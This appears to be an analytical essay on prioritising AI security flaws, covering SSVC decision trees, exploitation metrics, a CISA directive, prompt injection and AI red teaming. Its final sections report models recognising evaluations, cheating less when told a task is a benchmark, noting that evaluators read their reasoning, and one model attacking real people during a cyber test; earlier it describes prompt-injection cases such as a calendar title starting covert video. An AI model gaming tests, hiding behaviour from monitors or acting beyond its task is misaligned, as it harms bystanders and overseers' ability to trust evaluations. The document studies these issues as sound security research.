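| None | No | Partial | Track | Track | Track |
| None | No | Total | Track | Track | Track* |
| None | Yes | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| None | Yes | Total | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public PoC | No | Partial | Track | Track | Track* |
| Public PoC | No | Total | Track | Track* | Attend |
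| Public PoC | Yes | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public PoC | Yes | Total | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active | No | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| Active | No | Total | Track | Attend | Act |
| Active | Yes | Partial | Attend | Attend | Act |
| Active | Yes | Total | Attend | Act | Act |

"Track" means the organisation monitors the flaw and fixes it within its standard update timeline. "Track*" has the same timeline but calls for closer monitoring. "Attend" calls for supervisors' attention and a faster fix. "Act" also involves the organisation's leaders and calls for a fix as soon as possible.

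### A spam filter and a driving system

Two invented cases show how the tree applies to adversarial examples. In the first, researchers have published a way to word spam so that a common filter lets it through. Exploitation is "public PoC", and a spammer can automate the attack. The filter supports the work of several agencies and nobody gets hurt, so mission and well-being are medium. In the second, researchers have published a sticker attack that makes a driving system change lanes. The attack is not automatable because somebody has to place the stickers by hand. But a crash could destroy the car or kill several people, so mission and well-being are high.

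Technical impact is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as the component. An attacker who can force any output has total control of the model, but only partial control of the software around it. The 2019 report advises analysts to consider the nearest part that somebody can fix separately. That suggests rating the impact "total" if the maker can replace the model file alone, and "partial" if the maker only ships complete software updates.

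| System | Technical impact | Public PoC | Active exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Partial | Track | Attend |
| Spam filter | Total | Track* | Act |
| Driving system | Partial | Track* | Attend |
| Driving system | Total | Attend | Act |

These outcomes are more useful than scoring everything 10.0, and before any attacks the driving system ranks higher under either reading. But the choice of component can affect the priority as much as whether a failure lets spam through or crashes a car. Once attacks begin, both systems get the same priority if the analyst treats them alike, but if not, a spam filter can reach "Act" while a car stays at "Attend".

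It is also hard to tell whether an AI flaw is being exploited. Every path to "Act" requires evidence of active exploitation, but an adversarial input may look like one of the model's ordinary mistakes. CISA deliberately left out an "unknown" option and tells analysts to make the most reasonable assumption from past events. It acknowledges that this requires reliable historical evidence, which few owners of machine-learning systems are likely to have. Attack methods for neural networks are well known, so many of these flaws will probably be rated "public PoC" whether or not anyone is exploiting them.

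In CISA's version of SSVC, analysts record whether a mitigation exists, how hard it is to apply and whether it is a patch or a workaround, but none of this changes the priority. This is defensible, since a dangerous flaw is still dangerous when nobody can repair it. But "as soon as possible" is little help to the owner of a model that nobody knows how to fix. The 2019 applier tree suits this case better because a mitigation can lower the priority by reducing exposure. Neither version accounts for the risk that a change does damage, for example when retraining makes a model less accurate.

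### Estimating past exploitation

Spring later worked on the exploitation question with Peter Mell of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates every day, for each flaw with a CVE identifier, how likely it is that someone will observe an attack on it in the next 30 days. Its designers left past exploitation out of the inputs, so its scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. KEV lists record such flaws, but the lists may be incomplete.

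In May 2025 Mell and Spring proposed a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which uses old EPSS scores to estimate the probability that somebody has already observed an attack. In simplified form, if $p_i$ is the EPSS score at the start of the $i$-th 30-day period, then

$$\text{LEV} \approx 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

A flaw that scored 10% in each of six periods gets a LEV probability of $1 - 0.9^6$, or about 47%. Mell and Spring suggest ranking flaws by the highest of three numbers: the current EPSS score, the LEV probability, and 1 if the flaw is on a KEV list. They say the error in LEV is unknown because the exploitation data needed to test it is not public.

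LEV would be of little use for most flaws in trained models, because few of them have the CVE identifier it requires. The EPSS training data comes from companies that monitor business networks, and their sensors would probably miss a doctored image. CISA's KEV catalogue also requires a CVE identifier, and it lists only flaws with an available remedy.

### Prioritisation in 2026

Ranking flaws has become more pressing as AI tools find more of them. Known attacks involve only a small share of recorded flaws. Mell and Spring note that CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue held 1,228 in December 2024, about 0.5% of all CVE entries. However, the catalogue covers only flaws that matter to the US government or critical infrastructure.

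The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery on 30 July, with more than 700 people registered. Participants reported sharply higher workloads, duplicate reports and flaws that AI tools had made up. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence said that the number of published vulnerabilities was growing much faster than the number attackers use. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued against panic, since a CVE identifier is only a name and few of the named flaws need urgent action. Chris Nims of Capital One questioned the effort that goes into ranking, because engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. About 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes from a human. His argument is a good one for ordinary code, where fixes are becoming easier to produce, but it does not apply to a model that nobody knows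 how to repair.

CISA now requires federal civilian agencies to rank flaws using a method that draws on SSVC. On 10 June, CISA (2026) announced Binding Operational Directive 26-04, giving attackers' use of AI as one reason. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* that agencies no longer have to use CVSS and have until about 7 December to meet the new deadlines in every case. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that authorises cloud services, set the same date for its matching rules. CISA (2026) also ended its weekly CVSS-based bulletin on 28 September.

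CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* presents the directive as a table with four binary inputs: whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether the system is reachable from a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. Agencies must fix a KEV flaw within three days and check for signs of a break-in if the flaw gives total control and is either exposed or automatable. A flaw that is outside the catalogue, unexposed and not automatable can wait for the system's next major upgrade. Most other combinations allow 14 or 60 days.

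The directive's table has no input for mission or safety, the two judgements on which the pilot analysts agreed least. Leaving them out should make results more consistent, but it could reverse the order in which the two invented cases are fixed. Anyone can send email to the spam filter and a spammer can automate the attack, so an agency would have 14 days to fix a flaw that gives the attacker partial control. The driving system is not open to attack over a public network and someone has to place the stickers by hand, so its fix could wait for the next upgrade. CISA wrote the directive for federal information systems, where attacks usually come over a network, and it would be a poor guide for a vehicle fleet.

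Both cases also assume that the flaw has a CVE identifier. According to *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA publishes three of the four answers for every identifier, and agencies have to work out exposure themselves. In *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE*, Verma and Hindman (2026) counter that CISA's data service covers fewer than half of all CVE entries. They work for Securin, a security company, and so may have a commercial interest in the gap. The 2019 report anticipated part of the objection about data. An organisation can reuse its analysis of exposure and essential functions for many flaws, and the report suggests cautious defaults for anyone who lacks that analysis, such as assuming that a system is exposed.

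Missing answers from CISA are harder to replace, and the agency has lost staff while the number of flaws has grown. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs told Mascellino that CVSS alone had never been a reliable guide, but questioned who would ensure that agencies do real risk assessments after "deep cuts to CISA's budget and workforce". CISA still had an acting chief in November. Geller (2026), in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*, reported that an internal memo that month told senior leaders to consider a new set of priorities in every decision.

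## Do existing software security practices cover AI?

Musser and colleagues gave a qualified yes in April 2023. Their report summarises a July 2022 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held for security staff, machine-learning researchers, lawyers and officials. Most participants supported the recommendations, but the 17 authors, including Spring, caution that they do not all endorse every one.

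Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that AI models are software and that existing security policies should cover them. Dempsey, who later helped organise the workshop, thought that many people might not realise a policy applies to AI if it doesn't mention AI, but that separate AI policies would isolate AI from the rest of security. Dempsey therefore proposed keeping the existing policies and naming AI explicitly in them, at least for a while.

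### How AI vulnerabilities differ

Musser and colleagues describe four differences between AI vulnerabilities and ordinary software vulnerabilities:

- AI vulnerabilities come from an interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so developers often cannot predict them before training the model, or test every input afterwards.
- Patches can be costly or impossible, and retraining rarely comes with a guarantee against new flaws.
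- A vulnerability may vanish when the developer updates the model with new data, or may exist only in one customer's adjusted copy, so attacks and mitigations may not carry over between versions.
- People often disagree about what counts as a vulnerability, as with the sunglasses that hinder face recognition.

The participants thought these differences would complicate existing processes but did not justify creating separate ones. They expected CVE identifiers, CVSS scores and coordinated disclosure to work for many types of AI flaw if security teams had extra training and resources. This was an informed group's judgement, not the result of a trial. The report recommends that organisations "actively experiment" with extending the processes, which suggests that nobody yet knew how well they would work.

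Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, had emphasized the differences more. They describe a competition to make image classifiers resist adversarial examples. The winner's accuracy fell from 79% to 62% and its training used over a billion additional images, yet attacks still succeeded more than half the time. Defending against one attack can also make another easier. For instance, a defence that makes it harder to hide a tank in an image can make it easier to insert a false one. Even an available fix may cost too much. OpenAI found a bug that affected its language model GPT-3, but decided it wasn't serious enough to justify retraining at an estimated $4.6 million.

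Lohn and Hoffman concluded that more of the responsibility for security would move from vendors to users, who should therefore be told about flaws directly. They also thought it fairly safe to publish working attacks, because attacks on machine learning were brittle. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to fool a detector fails if the detector recognises the launcher in a single frame. That argument is now weak for language models, because in 2025 jailbreaks with almost the same wording worked on several companies' services.

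The two reports are closer than this suggests. Both expect more mitigation and fewer patches. Lohn co-wrote both, and Spring gave feedback on *Securing AI*. Lohn and Hoffman also acknowledge exceptions to each difference, such as Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware flaws whose fixes took a long time to arrive and slowed computers down, so security teams had already dealt with imperfect fixes.

Workshop participants disagreed about when to tell the public about flaws that can't be patched. One thought these flaws called for more secrecy, because disclosure would help attackers while defenders had no patch. Another thought users should learn of them sooner so that they could take precautions, since a period of secrecy is mainly useful for preparing a patch. The workshop reached no consensus on whether or how to change coordinated disclosure.

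Several participants thought AI vulnerabilities had more in common with algorithmic bias than with ordinary software flaws. The two have similar causes, since poor data and design choices can make a model biased or vulnerable even when its code has no mistakes. But measuring vulnerability is different from measuring bias, because an auditor can estimate bias from a model's errors on ordinary cases, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Musser and colleagues use the comparison to recommend that security researchers consult people who study bias, but they do not suggest abandoning the methods of software security.

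### Information, law and research

Most of the workshop's other recommendations concern institutions. Musser and colleagues could not tell how common attacks were, partly because many security teams lacked the expertise to detect them and had no trusted forum for reporting them. Among the case studies collected by MITRE, a research organisation, they found that only one by September 2022, the poisoning of the chatbot Tay, resembled a standard research attack carried out in the wild. They recommend that companies share information about attacks, and that people generally know when a high-risk AI system affects them.

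They ask agencies to explain how their existing powers apply to AI and to set minimum security standards, but they advise against a new offence of "AI hacking". The main US anti-hacking statute depends heavily on unauthorised access, and someone can mislead a car by putting tape on a stop sign, without accessing its computer. But prosecutors could probably charge someone who caused a crash that way under other laws, and a new offence might be too broad.

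The report also calls for more research, since by some counts adversarial machine learning made up less than 1% of academic work on AI. One participant said that a developer can add a model to a product in two lines of code, while defences can take hundreds. The report therefore recommends that governments fund open-source defensive tools and provide test beds and audits as well as written standards.

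### Secure by Design

In August 2023 Lai and Spring applied CISA's Secure by Design principle to AI. Under that principle, makers build in security from conception to end of life. Lai and Spring told AI engineers to start with existing security practices and add AI-specific ones where necessary. They also worried that AI was the "high interest credit card" of technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts create later.

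Musser and colleagues give an example of why the interest is high. By default, most machine-learning libraries process images with functions that attackers can exploit. Safer functions exist, but a developer who switches to them after training may have to retrain much of the model, because it learned from images processed with the old ones.

Lai and Spring's advice on model files shows how ordinary security applies to AI. Some model file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when a program opens the file, so an attacker can take over the computer before the model has made a prediction. A malformed file could also trigger a buffer overflow, which memory-safe languages prevent. The request that software bills of materials include models and data also extends an existing practice, and none of these measures requires a theory of adversarial examples.

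The post's most debatable claim is that AI-specific problems are "primarily important if the AI-enabled software system is otherwise secure". Lai and Spring reason that an attacker can also change a model's output by using well-established methods to break into the computer that runs it.

A simple calculation shows when this holds. Suppose an attacker succeeds through a conventional flaw with probability $p$ and through an AI-specific flaw with probability $q$, that the two are independent, and that either is enough. The total risk is

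$$1 - (1-p)(1-q)$$

and removing the AI-specific flaw reduces it by $q(1-p)$. If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.5, the risk only drops from 95% to 90%. If $p$ is 0.1, it drops from 55% to 10%, so work on the model is worth far more once the rest of the system is secure.

But the formula is symmetrical, so removing the conventional flaw reduces the risk by $p(1-q)$, which is small if the model is easy to fool. Lai and Spring's order of work therefore depends on conventional attacks being easier. That assumption was reasonable for an image classifier in 2023, but it is less reasonable for AI agents, which read text from strangers and can act on it.

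### When text misleads an agent

Heaton (2026), in *Prompt injection is not the new SQL injection*, mentions a demonstration of prompt injection in which researchers used the title of a calendar invitation to start a covert video stream of the victim. Heaton, a technology consultant, is summarising other people's research and does not describe the rest of the system. But sending an invitation is much easier than breaking into a server, and if the calendar and video software worked as designed, patching it would not have helped.

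The case is consistent with Lai and Spring's sentence, since they considered an AI-specific flaw in an otherwise secure system important. But it is a reason not to leave such flaws until last.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in December 2025 why prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, the most similar conventional flaw. In SQL injection, a website inserts a visitor's text into a database command, and the database carries out part of that text. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the text separate so that the database never interprets it as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and other text. It receives a single sequence of tokens, or pieces of text, and predicts the next one. A job applicant could therefore hide a line in a CV that tells a recruiter's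 model to approve it, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

Training and careful marking of outside text make these attacks harder, but David C thinks there may never be a complete fix. This is a serious objection to treating AI as ordinary software, because the standard remedy for a familiar kind of flaw is missing. Lai and Spring partly anticipated this objection when they wrote that adversarial inputs are conceptually similar to ordinary input validation failures but different in practice.

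The best available mitigations are still conventional. David C recommends using ordinary code to limit what the model can do, and favours reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, an assistant that reads a stranger's invitation could not start a video call. The rule makes assistants less useful, since many people want one that acts on outside email, and David C accepts that language models will be unsuitable for some jobs. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC later urged sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls for AI agents. These measures support Lai and Spring's advice to isolate and secure the traditional parts of a system, even if fixing those parts first is not always right.

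### Testing AI as software

In November 2024 Spring and Bawa made a similar argument about testing. They define AI red teaming as third-party safety and security evaluation. They treat it as part of AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which they treat as part of software TEVV. Verification usually means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation that it does what its users need. Spring and Bawa accept that AI requires different tools, but argue that the overall strategy can stay the same because three supposed peculiarities of AI are common to all software.

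Spring and Bawa begin with safety, using the case of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in 1986. They attribute the deaths to a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors are hard to reproduce, and programmers may struggle to find the lines responsible. The case shows that software could kill people, and that bugs could be hard to locate, long before modern AI. It is weaker evidence that existing tests are good enough, since the machine reached patients with the flaw in it. The US Food and Drug Administration has since updated its approval process, which suggests that software testing can adapt, but sometimes only after a disaster.

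Their example for reliability is automatic braking, which has to cope with unexpected pedestrians, slippery roads and drivers who follow too closely. Here engineers can calculate much of what they need. A car moving at speed $v$ on a road with friction coefficient $\mu$ needs roughly

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

to stop, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second that is about 29 metres if $\mu$ is 0.7 and 51 metres if it is 0.4, so testers know how early the brakes must engage and can add a safety margin. Nobody has a comparable formula for what a general-purpose chatbot should do with any request it might receive. Verification is difficult without a precise specification, although validation for a particular use is still possible.

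The braking example also doesn't clearly separate AI from ordinary software, because many cars use neural networks to detect pedestrians. It is better evidence that engineers can test a model as part of a larger system with a narrow purpose.

The third argument, that all software is "fundamentally probabilistic", is the weakest as stated. Spring and Bawa cite Rice's theorem, which concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a given behavior and others don't, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behavior.

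The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program eventually stops. Suppose that a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property, and that some program $G$ has it. (If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) For any program $M$ and input $w$, one can build a program that first runs $M$ on $w$ and then behaves like $G$. This program has the property if $M$ stops on $w$ and lacks it if $M$ runs forever. A procedure that could decide the property would therefore decide whether $M$ stops on $w$, which is impossible in general.

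The theorem applies even to fully deterministic programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. It is less relevant to a trained classifier than to much other software. A classifier that takes a 100-by-100 image with 256 grey levels has about $10^{24{,}082}$ possible inputs and gives an answer for each. A tester could in principle check them all, so the obstacle is the number of inputs, not undecidability. The theorem is more relevant to an agent that can write and run its own programs.

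Spring and Bawa's other examples are better. In 2021 the web server NGINX had a flaw that let an attacker take total control by changing one or a few bytes of input, so extreme sensitivity to small changes is not unique to AI. The effects of race conditions do vary from one run to the next, and testers can use the same statistics for them as for a model with random outputs. In either case, if a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

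### What red teaming should cover

Spring and Bawa want AI evaluators to learn from decades of software testing, but evaluators have not agreed on what red teaming involves. Participants in another workshop, whose findings CSET published in 2025, said there were no best practices for it. Many people use the term for attempts to make a language model produce forbidden outputs. CSET warns that such attempts can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, and that companies and the public often treat a completed exercise as an assurance of safety. Attempts to break into a computer network cannot prove the absence of weaknesses either.

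CSET also recommends testing whole systems instead of isolated models. As the calendar demonstration shows, a model that misreads an invitation does little harm until somebody connects it to a camera, and a test of the model alone would miss that connection.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, go further, wanting red teams involved at every stage from the first idea to retirement. A team might begin by asking whether a problem needs AI at all. They also criticise AI developers for neglecting existing cybersecurity knowledge, a position close to Spring and Bawa's. But their version of red teaming doesn't fit CISA's definition very well, because an outside evaluator usually arrives once there is something to evaluate. Much of what they propose for the early stages is closer to Secure by Design.

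### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently because it suspects a test, a problem that has grown since 2024 and that Spring and Bawa do not discuss. The 3,000-run calculation assumes that the test runs resemble real use. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, even a million clean runs could be weak evidence of how it behaves outside testing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, published new evidence in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the accompanying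 technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

The 96% figure alone does not show that the model changed its behaviour. Anthropic's own audit comes closer, finding that test awareness in Mythos 5.2 was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) quotes this finding in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, but objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

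In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). peralice calls the results, which come from a few days' work, very tentative. If they hold more widely, a test that is obviously a test could understate cheating about fivefold.

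Conventional software has also behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, which researchers exposed by measuring emissions on the road. Evaluators can likewise make tests of AI models more realistic and keep checking the models after release. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test detector deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the code. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to, and Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they recognise them.

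In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They looked for sabotage and separately examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real deployment.

A model can also wrongly believe that real events are part of a test. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think that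 nothing is real.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It tightened controls on the agents' internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests before resuming most of its evaluation work in the autumn (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).
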